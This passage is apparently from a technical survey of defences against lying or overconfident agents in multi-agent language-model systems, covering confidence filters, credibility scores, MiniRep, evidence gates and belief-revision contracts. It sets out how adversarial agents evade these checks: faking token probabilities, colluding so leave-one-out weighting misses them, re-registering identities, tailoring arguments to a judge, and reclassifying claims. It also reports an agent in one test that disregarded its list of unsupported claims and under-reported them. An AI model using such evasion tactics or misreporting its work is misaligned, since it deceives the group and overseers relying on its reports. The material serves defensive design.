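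The experiment's design does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. The false answer always had the forceful style and the true one the neutral style, so nobody can tell how many errors the style caused. The false answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, and a 3-billion-parameter model may well favour some of them without any persuasion. A run with neutral explanations for both answers would have separated the effect of the style from the model's existing errors.

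### Defences that re-score the agent

Other defences replace the stated confidence with a score from another source. Agents still don't have to give evidence for their reports, and each defence has its own requirements.

| Defence | What the score measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level confidence | How sure the model was of each word it wrote | Trustworthy token probabilities from every agent, including the attacker |
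| Credibility scoring | The agent's part in past successes and failures | Known outcomes or a capable judge, and lasting identities |
| Leave-one-out weighting | How the group's result changes when the agent is removed | An honest majority, and liars that don't back each other up |
| MiniRep | The current answer, adjusted for the agent's record | Lasting identities, a list of which agents run which model, and enough honest agents for agreement to mean something |

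### Token-level confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it is confident when one token has nearly all of the probability. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) measures this confidence with entropy, the same quantity that Farr and colleagues applied to search maps. Entropy is low when the model is confident. The paper's score for a message averages only the highest token entropies, so that many predictable tokens don't dilute the effect of a few uncertain ones.

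The program turns this into a confidence score. It can then either withhold messages that score below a threshold, or attach the score to each message and instruct the receivers to discount messages with low scores.

The attackers in the tests wrote messages that closely resembled honest ones. This defeated older defences, which convert each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and remove the outliers. Across three models and three sets of questions, using token-level confidence as a defence raised accuracy under attack by 5.6 to 19.1 percentage points compared with no defence. With Llama 3.1 8B on the maths questions, accuracy under attack was 58.6% without the defence and 77.7% with it, compared with 87.2% when there was no attack.

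How much it helped depended on the attack. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

| Attacker's approach | No defence | Token-level confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Moves gradually towards the wrong answer | 36.6% | 62.8% |
| Adds a short instruction to an honest-looking message | 39.6% | 48.6% |
| Sets the honest agents against each other | 40.2% | 46.8% |

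The last attack probably did well because it makes the honest agents uncertain too, which leaves a smaller gap for the score to detect.

Confidence also becomes less useful for telling attackers from honest agents as the agents talk. Without filtering, the score for how well it separated them fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third. If this is the usual measure of detection, guessing would score 0.5. Withholding doubtful messages from the start kept the score at 0.75. Honest agents repeat what they hear, so by the time a late filter starts, the false claim is in everybody's messages.

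An attacker can get around a filter based on token probabilities in at least two ways. It can train its model to write the false argument fluently, since low entropy means only that the model put most of the probability on a few tokens at each step. The insider in Ju and colleagues' debates had learned to persuade, and such a filter removed little of its influence. The attacker can also run its model on its own machine and send invented probabilities, which makes the score a self-report again. The defence is more plausible when a trusted company hosts every model and returns the probabilities itself.

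### Credibility from past answers

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility that starts at a default value such as 0.5. After each question, the group receives a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 for its answer, and each agent gets a score $s$ for its contribution. The program then updates each agent's credibility $C$:

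$$C_{\text{new}} = C\,(1 + \eta\, s\, r)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast it moves. With a rate of 0.1, an agent that contributed 0.6 towards a completely wrong answer drops from 0.5 to 0.47. After ten such answers it has fallen to about 0.27. An agent that argued against the mistake and had no effect on the answer loses nothing.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested groups of five agents, three of which were told to mislead. A coordinating model wrote the final answer, with or without seeing the agents' credibility scores. On GSM8K, the scores raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 group from 65% to 75.5%. They write that accuracy rose by 6 to 30 points for every model and benchmark, but their results vary more, with a gain of 51 points for one model on open-ended research questions and a loss of 7 points for another.

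The liars were in the majority, but they were easily persuaded, which made the test less demanding than it sounds. On GSM8K, a plain majority vote beat the credibility scores. Some adversaries had changed their minds after reading the honest agents' arguments and voted for the right answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries might behave less predictably.

The credibility scores also depend on a judge. In the main tests, GPT-4o mini judged how good the group's answer was and how much each agent had contributed. When Llama 3.2 3B was the judge, accuracy for the best group on GSM8K dropped by 54%. On 50 programming tasks, where even GPT-4o mini judged poorly, the groups with credibility scores solved 12–16%, while a single agent working before any discussion solved 32%. The researchers point out that anyone with a strong enough judge could ask it the question directly.

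As with MARGIN, an adaptive liar can save its lies for the questions that matter. It can also tailor its arguments to the judge, which reads the full conversation when it assigns credit. The researchers hide the scores from the agents to make this harder, but an agent can still guess what the judge rewards.

### Removing one agent at a time

Leave-one-out weighting doesn't need a record. The program calculates the group's result with and without each agent and reduces the weight of any agent whose removal changes the result suspiciously.

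Removing one agent at a time measures each agent's influence on the group's estimate, and the server case is well suited to this method. Adding the agents' log-odds gives a 95% probability that the server failed. Without the fifth agent, the probability falls to 16%, while removing any of the other four changes it by less than 2 percentage points. An honest agent with a log proving the failure would stand out just as much, so high influence alone doesn't show that an agent inflated its confidence.

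Two liars can hide each other from a program that removes one agent at a time. If a sixth agent also reports a failure with 0.99 confidence, the group's probability of failure rises to 99.9%. Removing either liar lowers it to 95%, a change of under 5 percentage points, and the conclusion stays the same, so the program finds no agent with unusual influence.

Checking pairs would catch these two, but it could miss three liars working together. Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit, solve this problem by averaging an agent's effect over every possible subgroup. Ebrahimi and colleagues use them when the agents answer separately. Ten agents form 1,024 subgroups, and if the agents talk to each other, each subgroup would need its own debate. The researchers therefore used a judge for groups that communicate.

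Some versions compare each agent with the rest of the group instead of measuring its influence. These work as long as most agents are honest. If five of ten agents lie and all back the same wrong answer against the five honest agents, every agent has four others on its side and five against it. A rule that considers only who agrees with whom then can't tell the liars from the honest agents. Even with far fewer liars, a few honest mistakes can be enough to make the liars' group the larger one.

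### MiniRep: a record checked against the current answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, designed their system to handle agents that build a good reputation and then exploit it. In their example, ten agents try to find the centre of the circle $x^2 - 6x + y^2 + 2y = 9$. Seven agents correctly answer (3, −1), but three with strong reputations answer (3, 1). If those three have a weight of 0.9 each and the others 0.3 each, the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 2.7 to 2.1.

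MiniRep reduces an agent's weight, even if its record is good, when either of two checks finds a problem with its current answer. The first check gives the answer a quality score based on its agreement with other agents' answers and a small language model's assessment of its content. The second uses a simpler network to look for signs of manipulation, such as attempts to override instructions or an unexplained change of answer between rounds. If MiniRep halved the weights of the three agents in the example, their total weight would be 1.35 and the correct answer would win.

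The program also caps groups of agents that run the same underlying model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Agreement among ten copies of one model is much weaker support than agreement among ten different models. The program then selects some of the agents, takes a weighted vote among them, and updates their records.

The tests covered seven attacks, including liars that all give the same wrong answer, liars that reach it by different arguments, and liars that behave well at first. Combining the attacks with different mixes of models and choices of corrupted agents gave 112 conditions for each set of questions. On MATH problems under attack, MiniRep averaged 61.95%, compared with 54.37% for the best of seven rival methods. It beat every rival in 84 of the 112 conditions. The rivals included majority voting and several older reputation systems, but not CP-WBFT, SAC or credibility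 scoring, so the results don't show which of these newer defences is strongest.

MiniRep assumes that agents keep the same identity and that a registry correctly lists the model behind each one. An attacker can break the first assumption by registering under new names, and can evade the cap by spreading its agents over several models or lying about which models they run. The agreement score also disadvantages a lone honest agent that has noticed something the others missed.

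MiniRep never learns the correct answers, so it updates each agent's reputation from the same quality and risk scores it used for the vote. If a liar writes an answer that passes those checks, its reputation can improve, and its next lie starts with more weight.

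## How an evidence gate works: coverage, staleness and contradiction

An evidence gate checks the evidence an agent attaches to its report, whereas the defences tested so far weight a report by assessing the agent that sent it or the wording of its answer.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) comes closest to a complete design. It describes a program that sits between a company's AI agents and the tools they use. For each action an agent proposes, the program checks whether the required documents are present, current, signed and free of contradiction, then allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person for review. But the program doesn't combine beliefs, and no published system appears to run all three checks on a group's shared conclusion. The gate described here therefore joins parts of separate designs, and there are no test results for the combination.

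### The procedure

1. The gate receives a claim and its evidence. It stores the reported confidence but doesn't use it.
2. It authenticates each item of evidence and drops any whose origin it can't confirm.
3. It looks up the items that this kind of claim requires and measures coverage.
4. It drops stale items and measures coverage again.
5. It compares the remaining items with the claim, with each other and with evidence it admitted earlier.
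6. It admits, discounts, defers or rejects the report.

An admitted report changes the shared belief at full weight, and a discounted one changes it at reduced weight. A rejected report has no effect, and a deferred report has none until the gate obtains a further reading.

Without the second count in step 4, an agent could satisfy the list with old readings. Coverage is also the only check that stops a report with no evidence, because such a report has no stale items or contradictions and so passes the other two.

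Authentication ties each item to a source, a time and a subject. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) accepts a receipt only if it matches the agent that made the call, the data it sent and the operation it performed. For example, a list of available tools shows that a log reader exists, but not that the fifth server agent could use it. If the records contradict each other or belong to the wrong source, the program returns "measurement invalid" instead of a verdict. A gate also needs to separate invalid measurements from verdicts, because a broken record gives no information about the server.

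### Coverage

Let $R_h$ be the list of items that claim $h$ requires, and $E$ the authenticated evidence. Coverage is then

$$\mathrm{cov}(h,E)=\frac{\big|\{r\in R_h:\ \text{some item in } E \text{ supplies } r\}\big|}{|R_h|}$$

For a claim about the state of a server, the list might contain the response to a test request, the status of the main process, the last heartbeat (a signal the server sends regularly while running) and the error log. An agent that attaches the first three has a coverage of 0.75. Each item counts only once, even if the agent attaches several copies of it.

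What an agent can observe also limits its coverage. In *6G Reasoning Agent Societies*, each agent in a mobile network has a public list of the counters it reads, called its mask. The agent that gave the unsupported load score of 70 also scored signalling and mobility. Its mask supports only the last two of these three scores, so its coverage is two thirds. The paper defines an agent's belief as the part of its message that the mask supports, so the load score in this agent's belief is blank.

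Instead of calculating a share, the study estimates the scores expected from an agent with that mask and penalises departures from them. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Where the agent has no counter, the expected distribution is uninformative, so definite scores are penalised. If the expected scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the penalty for scores clustered around 70 would be about 2.3 bits with a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 3.6 bits with a standard deviation of 2. Extra certainty therefore increases the penalty here, whereas it increases the agent's influence in a confidence-weighted vote.

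A mask shows what an agent could have read, but doesn't prove that the agent read it. The fifth server agent may have full access to the error log and never have opened it. The gate can use the mask to rule out claims that rely on items the agent couldn't access, but it still needs the items themselves.

An agent could also raise its coverage by leaving things off the list, which shrinks the denominator. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a system in which agents fill in tables from web searches. If the agents have filled five of the six cells in one table and found no rows for a second table with four columns, counting only the existing cells would give a coverage of 83%. SearchOS adds the empty table's four columns to the denominator, which lowers coverage to 50%. It still can't count rows that no agent has discovered.

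How much coverage is enough depends on the claim. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues require an accepted item of every type on the list, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change record. A lower threshold would tolerate a missing heartbeat. That may be sensible, since some of the network agents in Yan and colleagues' tests were usually right after running about half of the listed commands. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* suggests making it harder to raise confidence in a claim than to lower it. Support might require several independent attestations, while one strong contradicting item would count against the claim. That suits a server that people depend on, but an attacker who wants to cast doubt then has to forge only one item.

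Some claims will have no list, so the formula will divide by zero. A program that doesn't handle this case might treat the result as full coverage. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues send unknown actions to a person. The belief-revision design leaves the shared belief unchanged or makes it less certain.

### Staleness

Evidence can go out of date because time has passed or because its source has changed. Let $t$ be the present time, $t_e$ the time of the reading and $L_e$ its age limit. Let $H$ be a hash of the source, a short code calculated from the content that changes when the content does. Then

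$$\mathrm{fresh}(e)=\mathbf{1}\big[t-t_e\le L_e\big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[H_{t}(e)=H_{t_e}(e)\big]$$

is 1 if the item is still usable and 0 if it is stale. A designer can apply both conditions or only one.

*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) is a memory for coding agents that work on the same program over many sessions. It relies on change alone to detect stale claims. When an agent has verified that a piece of code behaves correctly, the memory stores that claim with a hash of the exact values and logic that the check used.

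In the paper's example, one function reads a base rate of 0.10 from a table and another reads a VIP rate of 0.80 from the same table. A new version of the table has the same base rate but no VIP rate. The claim about the base rate stays fresh, but the claim about the VIP rate becomes stale, and EA-Graph marks it "unprovable" because nobody has the new value. The program keeps using 0.80, because losing the proof doesn't show that the value is wrong.

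A hash of the whole file would have withdrawn both claims. Hsu and colleagues tested the memory on generated code projects with 96 behaviours each. File-level checks flagged about 88 of the 96 behaviours, though the changes had affected only about 17.

EA-Graph also grades the evidence for each fact as unknown, partial or proven, and separately labels the fact fresh or stale. An answer that depends on several facts gets the lowest grade among them. But if any of them is stale, the program refuses the query, whatever the grades, and lists what the agent has to check again. A language model's output can't be recorded as proven until a fixed procedure or an observation has confirmed it.

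A single quality score would hide the difference between stale evidence and missing evidence. A signed server log from 40 minutes ago and an agent's guess from one minute ago might both score 0.5, but the log needs a new reading, while the guess needs some evidence to support it. VeriWeave combines currency (how recent the evidence is), authority and signature into one trust score with a threshold of 0.76. In principle, a strong signature could then make up for an old date, unless currency is weighted heavily enough to prevent it.

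The test gave the approach some support. After an update, agents had to sort their earlier claims into unaffected, affected and unprovable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median F1 score of 1.00 with EA-Graph and 0.27 with ordinary written notes. Claude Sonnet 5 scored so well without EA-Graph that the comparison was inconclusive. Every fact in the test had the grade "proven", so the rules for combining grades remain untested.

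Hashes suit sources that the gate can easily reread, such as files and settings. A running server has no stored content to compare, so the gate has to take a new reading to detect a change in its condition. An age limit is less precise but workable for servers. The limit should differ between items, since a heartbeat may be worthless after a minute while the server's configuration stays valid for weeks. Hashes also miss any dependency that nobody recorded. If the VIP function reads a third value that isn't in the memory, that value can change without the gate marking the claim as stale.

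Old evidence isn't always stale. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) counts the use of an old state as a fault only if something has verifiably replaced that state and the replacement was visible before the agent used the old one. It exempts deliberate use of an older version, authorised returns to one, and claims that are explicitly about the past. For example, a log from 9.20 remains good evidence that the server was down at 9.20.

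Designers can also give evidence less weight as it ages. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) does this for vehicles that share what their sensors detect. Its trust estimates drift back towards their starting values over time. Observations that fail the eligibility rules add nothing to the estimates and don't stop the drift, so an agent can't use them to stay trusted.

### Contradiction

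SEPM, the memory system that ranks evidence by source, stores each fact under a key made of a thing and a property, such as the server and its state. Its ranking has two tiers between official state and agents' own inferences: tool observations, then verified artifacts such as files. Let $E_k^{*}$ be the fresh evidence about key $k$ in the highest tier available, and $v_h$ the value that the claim gives. The gate finds a contradiction if these don't all agree:

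$$\mathrm{conflict}(k)=\mathbf{1}\Big[\,\big|\{\mathrm{val}(e):e\in E_k^{*}\}\cup\{v_h\}\big|>1\Big]$$

SEPM compares the items of evidence only with each other. Also comparing them with the claim catches an agent that attaches a genuine log contradicting its own report.

| What the highest tier contains | *SEPM*'s response |
|---|---|
| Items that agree | Accepts the value |
| Different values from one source at different times | Uses the latest |
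| Different values from one source at the same time | Leaves the state unresolved |
| Different values from different sources | Takes a fresh official or tool reading |
| Only agents' inferences | Looks for outside evidence, and lets the agents negotiate if there is none |

The rule that the latest value wins applies only within a single source. If it applied across sources, an attacker could win any dispute by reporting last. SEPM has no age limit, so an old official record can outrank a tool reading from a minute ago. A newer report that conflicts with the stored state prompts another observation, but removing stale items before comparing the rest is safer.

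Some apparent contradictions are updates. *ElephantBroker* (2026), another memory for AI agents, distinguishes a fact that a newer one has replaced from two facts that conflict, and penalises both cases when it selects facts for an agent to read. If nobody has recorded how two facts are related, it detects conflicts by looking for very similar statements with a large gap in confidence. That test seems badly suited to inflated reports. If "the server is healthy" and "the server has failed" both carry a confidence of 0.99, there is no gap, and the program would miss the conflict.

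Readings are also noisy. In *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent declares a contradiction only after its error measure has exceeded a limit a set number of times within a recent window. It then looks for evidence that distinguishes between the competing explanations, and stops when one is far enough ahead of all the others. Waiting for repeated errors keeps the agent from overreacting to one lost message, but slows its response to a real failure. *Beyond Corrected Memory* instead allows for delay by treating a contradiction as unresolved only if both versions are still active at a checkpoint announced in advance.

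Merging the coverage and contradiction checks into one measure of support can hide whether evidence is missing or conflicting. For example, the margin score in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which covers scientific claims, is near zero both when there is no evidence on either side and when there is strong evidence on both. Caution is right in both cases, but a missing log needs different follow-up from two conflicting logs.

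### Hard limits or graded weights

*Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) argues against all-or-nothing gates, because discarding a message is the best choice only if the sender has no valid information. Some errors are also worse than others. The paper's mobile-network example assigns a penalty of 1.00 to mistaking a surge of signalling traffic for an idle cell, but 0.12 to mistaking normal traffic for a surge.

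They propose a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w=1-\exp\!\left(-\eta\,\frac{S}{N+\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the precision the sender claims. $N$ is the divergence between its message and what the receiver would expect from an agent with the same counters. The constant $\eta$ sets the scale, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

In a simulated surge, the receiver and three of its four peers wrongly judged the cell idle. A gate based on disagreement ranked all three wrong peers above the correct one, which differed most from the group. The formula gave the correct peer a weight of 0.45 and the others at most 0.17. This is a strong argument against gates that penalise disagreement, but a weaker one against gates that check evidence. Only the correct peer was reading the signalling counters, so a coverage rule that required those counters would have admitted its report and held back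 the others, provided the designer had known to include the counters in the rule.

The sender can also choose $S$ under this formula. If the beliefs are normal distributions, $S$ grows in direct proportion to the claimed precision, while $N$ grows only with its logarithm. Suppose the receiver expects a score of 35 with a standard deviation of 10, and the sender claims 70. If the sender cuts its stated standard deviation from 10 to 1, $S$ rises by a factor of 100 and $N$ by only 30%, so the ratio rises 77-fold. Chergui and colleagues propose to discourage this by grading each agent's reputation with a proper scoring rule, which again requires a record. Under such a rule, an agent gets its best expected score by stating its true probabilities.

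*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) combines several measures of quality $c_j$ in a weighted geometric mean:

$$C=\prod_j \max(\varepsilon,c_j)^{\alpha_j}$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and the small floor $\varepsilon$ stops a single zero from reducing the whole score to zero. Suppose a designer gives coverage, freshness and consistency equal weight, with a floor of 0.01. An agent with no evidence gets 0 for coverage but 1 for each of the others, because it attached nothing that could be old or contradictory. Its score is 0.215, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.67.

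Multiplying the fifth server agent's log-odds by 0.215 still gives it too much influence. The group's probability that the server is healthy would fall from 83.5% to 65%, or to 41% if the agent reported 0.9999, which would reverse the conclusion. Log-odds have no upper limit, and scaling them down doesn't create one, so a graded weight needs either a cap on confidence or a weight of zero for unsupported reports. Grading makes more sense for better-supported reports, such as those with three items out of four.

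### The server case behind a gate

Suppose the gate requires all four items, each no more than ten minutes old, for any claim about the server. The four agents that report "healthy" at 0.6 each attach their own complete set of recent readings. The table shows what happens to the fifth agent's report of failure.

| Fifth agent's evidence | Coverage before and after removing stale items | Gate's decision | Group's probability of "healthy" |
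|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the server is healthy | 0 and 0 | Reject | 83.5% |
| Four genuine readings, 40 minutes old | 1 and 0 | Defer and take a new reading | 83.5% until then |
| Four fresh readings that show a failure | 1 and 1, with a conflict | Defer and take a reading that can settle it | 83.5%, marked as disputed |
| None, because the agent lost its log, and the server has failed | 0 and 0 | Reject | 83.5%, which is wrong |

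In the first case, only the four supported reports count. Their combined odds of 5.06 to 1 give an 83.5% probability of "healthy", whereas the sum without the gate gave a 95% probability of failure.

The readings are 40 minutes old, so they would support a claim that the server failed then, but not the agent's claim that it is down now. Deferring is better than rejecting, because a recent failure is a good reason to look again. A designer could instead halve the report's weight every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, its log-odds would count for one sixteenth of their original value, and the group would put 79% on "healthy". But the report would still reverse the group's conclusion until it was about 15 minutes old.

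Fresh conflicting readings are harder to resolve. Both sides have tool observations from different sources, so SEPM's rules call for another observation. Repeating the test request from the fifth agent's machine might only confirm that this machine can't reach the server. A request from a third location could distinguish a failed server from a broken connection. Meanwhile, the group needs a confidence level to act on. It can keep its 83.5% and mark the claim as disputed, or set aside the evidence on both sides and return to 50%. The first choice is better if an unnecessary restart would do more harm than a missed failure. Otherwise, the second is better.

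An attacker can exploit deferral by creating conflicts. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) gave language models the outputs of four cyberattack detectors, one of which was corrupted. The models adopted the corrupted detector's wrong label in at most 9% of cases, but they declined to answer more often as its stated confidence rose. The smaller model, Qwen-7B, declined 1% of the time when the corrupted detector reported a confidence of 0.5 and 13% when it reported 0.99. The larger Qwen-14B declined in 29–48% of cases. The paper's conflict check kept the rate of declined answers at 5–7% whatever confidence the detector reported. A gate that ignores stated confidence stops attackers from causing more deferrals by inflating it, although forged evidence could still cause delays.

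In the last row, the fifth agent saw the server fail and then lost its log. The gate can't distinguish this agent from the one in the first row, so it treats them alike, and the group remains fairly sure that the failed server is healthy. Without the gate, the group would have been right. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* includes a rule that limits the damage: a missing record is not evidence that nothing happened. Counting the lost log as evidence for "healthy" would break this rule and raise the group's confidence above 83.5%.

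How much the gate loses by excluding unsupported reports depends on how often those reports are right. If the agents' errors are independent, admitting such a report would improve the group's verdict only when reports of that kind are right more than 83.5% of the time. Where an undetected failure is much worse than a test request, the gate should respond to an unsupported alarm by requesting a reading, but still keep the alarm out of the shared belief. This caution takes time and staff. In one comparison, VeriWeave sent for review 30 of the 80 cases that two human annotators would have allowed.

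### Who sets the limits

An agent that can change the rules doesn't need to forge evidence. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues consider attacks in which an agent asks to be judged under an older policy, or swaps one tool for another with the same risky effect. If claims about slowdowns required only one reading, the fifth server agent could try something similar by calling the failure a "slowdown". The designer therefore has to fix the lists, age limits and thresholds before any report arrives, and the gate, rather than the agent, has to classify the claim.

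The gate also has to enforce its findings. In Hsu and colleagues' test, EA-Graph gave the agents a list of claims that had lost their support. In 13 of 14 sessions, the agent's final report matched that list exactly. In the other, the list was correct, but the agent persuaded itself to disregard most of it, though nobody had told it to cheat, and reported only 22% of the claims it should have withdrawn.

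Reported confidence is a poor entry test even for honest models, because it responds weakly to evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), cutting the number of video frames a model saw from 18 to 6 lowered its reported confidence by only 3.3%, and the probability it assigned to its chosen answer rose by 0.6%. A threshold on either number would have let through many answers with most of their evidence missing. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) cites a finding by Prakash that systems that assign tasks according to self-reported quality can do worse than chance when agents can inflate their reports.

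SEPM's cut-off of 0.70 is such a threshold. The fault would be smaller if a trusted program assigned the confidence, but SEPM's rules don't specify who does. The cut-off can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the fifth agent attaches a tool reading at 0.99, and another agent has a contradictory tool reading at 0.65. The cut-off removes the second reading before the contradiction check, so the program finds no conflict and accepts the failure.

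SearchOS chooses between items of evidence first by the tier of their source, then by how well they fit the question, and last by confidence, which it adjusts for the source's authority. An inflated confidence figure can therefore affect the choice only when items are equal in source tier and fit.

Stated confidence can also regain its influence after the gate admits a report, if the group weights the report by the agent's own 0.99. The gate can prevent this by basing the weight on the type of evidence. Suppose it has admitted the fifth agent's four fresh readings, and such sets of readings have been right 95% of the time. It can then enter 0.95 in the log-odds sum, whatever confidence the agent stated. The group would estimate a 79% chance of failure instead of 95%, and the agent couldn't change that estimate by reporting higher confidence.

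## What has been proved and tested about evidence gates

An evidence gate can keep unsupported claims out of a group's conclusion, and it can help the group reach the correct one. Keeping out unsupported claims is far easier, since a gate that rejects every claim would do it perfectly. In most tests so far, gates have reduced unsupported conclusions. Whether they also lead to more correct conclusions depends largely on what the system does after a gate rejects a report. The tests have mostly used honest or persuasive agents, and seldom agents that deliberately overstate their confidence.

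### Contracts written before the discussion

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* has the most developed theory. Each agent has a belief, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis on a fixed list. A program outside the agents, called the router, stores and updates these beliefs. Before the discussion starts, the designer publishes a contract for each agent. The contract pairs each trigger, a condition on the messages the agent receives, with a rule for updating the agent's belief. It also ranks the triggers by priority and sets a fallback for rounds in which no trigger applies.

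The triggers look for evidence tokens. A token is a record with a type, content, provenance, a time and a signature. It might hold a tool's output, a passage from an approved source, or a verifying model's judgement that a passage supports a claim. In each round, the router goes through these steps:

1. It collects the tokens in the agent's incoming messages and sets aside any that it can't validate.
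2. It finds the triggers that the messages satisfy and selects the one with the highest priority.
3. It identifies the valid tokens that justify this trigger, and checks that there is at least one.
4. It applies the trigger's update rule, or the fallback if no trigger applies or a check fails.
5. It logs the messages, the decision and the new belief.

Agents remain free to argue, and an argument may prompt somebody to look for evidence. But a message without a valid token leads only to the fallback, which in the paper's main version moves the belief slightly towards even odds:

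$$b'(h) = (1-\lambda)\,b(h) + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $b(h)$ is the probability of hypothesis $h$, $n$ is the number of hypotheses, and $\lambda$ is at least 0 and less than 1.

In the paper's example, an agent gives a news claim a 60% chance of being true. A peer writes that everyone agrees it is false, but attaches no evidence. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the router lowers the agent's belief to 59%. In the next round, a peer sends a valid fact-check that contradicts the claim. The contract's rule for such a token divides the odds by four, which lowers the belief to about 26%, so the agent now favours "false".

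### Why talk alone cannot change the leading hypothesis

Two guarantees cover any round in which no valid token arrives. If $b^t$ is the belief in round $t$, then

$$\arg\max_h b^{t+1}(h) = \arg\max_h b^{t}(h), \qquad \max_h b^{t+1}(h) \le \max_h b^{t}(h)$$

The leading hypothesis stays the same, and its probability doesn't rise.

The proof takes a few lines. Every trigger requires a valid token, so without one the router applies the fallback. For any two hypotheses $h$ and $h'$, the fallback multiplies the gap between their probabilities by the same factor:

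$$b'(h) - b'(h') = (1-\lambda)\big(b(h) - b(h')\big)$$

The ranking therefore can't change. The highest probability, $m$, becomes $(1-\lambda)m + \lambda/n$, which can't exceed $m$ because $m$ is at least $1/n$. The same argument applies to every round, so both guarantees hold for a discussion of any length.

They rest on four assumptions:

- The list of hypotheses is finite and stays fixed.
- Every trigger requires at least one valid token.
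- The fallback preserves the leading hypothesis and never raises the highest probability.
- The router rejects any update without supporting tokens, and calculates the new belief itself or verifies the calculation.

None of these assumptions is about the agents' honesty, so the guarantees hold even if every agent lies, whereas Self-Anchored Consensus needs an honest majority. The guarantees don't ensure that the group is right, because a group that starts out wrong stays wrong if nobody finds a valid token. According to the paper, a gate isn't the only way to satisfy the guarantees. A rule that diluted the belief after every message, with or without evidence, would also satisfy them, but it would never correct a mistake.

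The second guarantee leaves a small opening for an attacker. Suppose the router holds the server group's 83.5% belief that the server is healthy, and the fifth agent repeats its unsupported report every round while nobody sends new evidence. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the belief falls to 80% after one round and 62% after ten. It never falls below 50%, so the leading hypothesis doesn't change. But if the operators restart the server whenever the belief drops below 70%, five rounds of unsupported reports are enough to trigger a restart. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes this opening and still satisfies both guarantees, but an unsupported belief then no longer fades.

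### When a confidence figure can still matter

Once a valid token arrives, those two guarantees no longer apply, and a contract may let other parts of the message affect the result. For example, an update rule could require a log and then multiply the group's odds by the sender's stated odds. The gate would block a report of 0.99 sent without a log, but if the sender attached even a weak log, the rule would still multiply by the full stated odds.

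The paper therefore adds a condition called token invariance, which requires the triggers, the update rules, the fallback and the choice of supporting tokens to depend only on the valid tokens. If the router's decisions also depend only on tokens, two sets of messages with the same valid tokens produce the same new belief, even if their wording, sender or stated confidence differs. This theorem bears most directly on confidence inflation, but the designer has to build in the token invariance it requires.

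The result extends to networks. If each agent sees the same valid tokens in the same rounds of two discussions, its beliefs are the same in both, whatever else the agents wrote. When agents forward every token they hold, all tokens reach all agents within as many rounds as the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between agents. In a star network, that takes two rounds. Abedini and colleagues found that an attacker at the hub of a star was the most persuasive. Under token-invariant contracts, the hub agent can't change other agents' beliefs with text alone. It could still refuse to pass evidence on, which the forwarding result doesn't rule out because it assumes reliable delivery.

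Another theorem gives the possible causes of the first mistake. When a correct belief becomes wrong, at least one of these must have happened: the router miscalculated, it accepted tokens that failed a check, a token was stale or belonged to another case, a token was false, or the contract's update rule was unsound. This narrows an investigation, although deciding whether a token is false requires outside knowledge.

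Requiring signatures from several validators reduces the risk of a false token. Suppose a token needs signatures from three of five validators, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each one. The chance of a false claim getting three signatures is then at most 0.9%. This bound assumes that honest validators never sign a false claim, so it doesn't cover cases where an attacker deceives an honest validator.

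### Simulated groups

In the paper's first simulation, 20 agents discussed two hypotheses for ten rounds without any evidence. In the comparison group, each agent blended its belief with its neighbours' and then sharpened the result by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. In a fully connected network, 48.8% of the comparison group's 500 runs ended with every agent at least 90% sure of the wrong answer, while none of the runs with contracts did.

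That zero does not reflect a gain in accuracy, because each agent was equally likely to start out favouring the right or the wrong hypothesis, and the contracts preserved those first choices. The sharpening step also built overconfidence into the comparison group.

One illustrative run comes closer to confidence inflation. Three quarters of the agents gave the true hypothesis a probability of 55–65%, and the rest were 95–99% sure of the false one. The average belief in the truth was about 46%, so a group that averages probabilities starts out favouring the false hypothesis even though most of its members favour the true one. Under contracts, the confident minority couldn't convert the others, but it continued to believe the false hypothesis.

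A second simulation gave the router 2,000 pairs of message sets with identical valid tokens but different senders, wording and confidence fields. The two sets in each pair produced identical updates. The router's code ignored those fields, so the test checks the program rather than how language models respond to false claims made with high confidence.

A third simulation included errors in the evidence. In each of 400 trials, 25 agents began with mostly wrong beliefs, and five of them held one evidence token each. Each token had a label stating which hypothesis it supported, and the label was wrong 20% of the time. The agents passed tokens along for eight rounds. In one version the label errors were independent, and in the other all five labels were right or wrong together.

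| Method | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Pooling opinions as well as tokens | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| Counting tokens only, no threshold | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Contract requiring one or three agreeing tokens | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Contract requiring five agreeing tokens | 51.1% | 84.0% |

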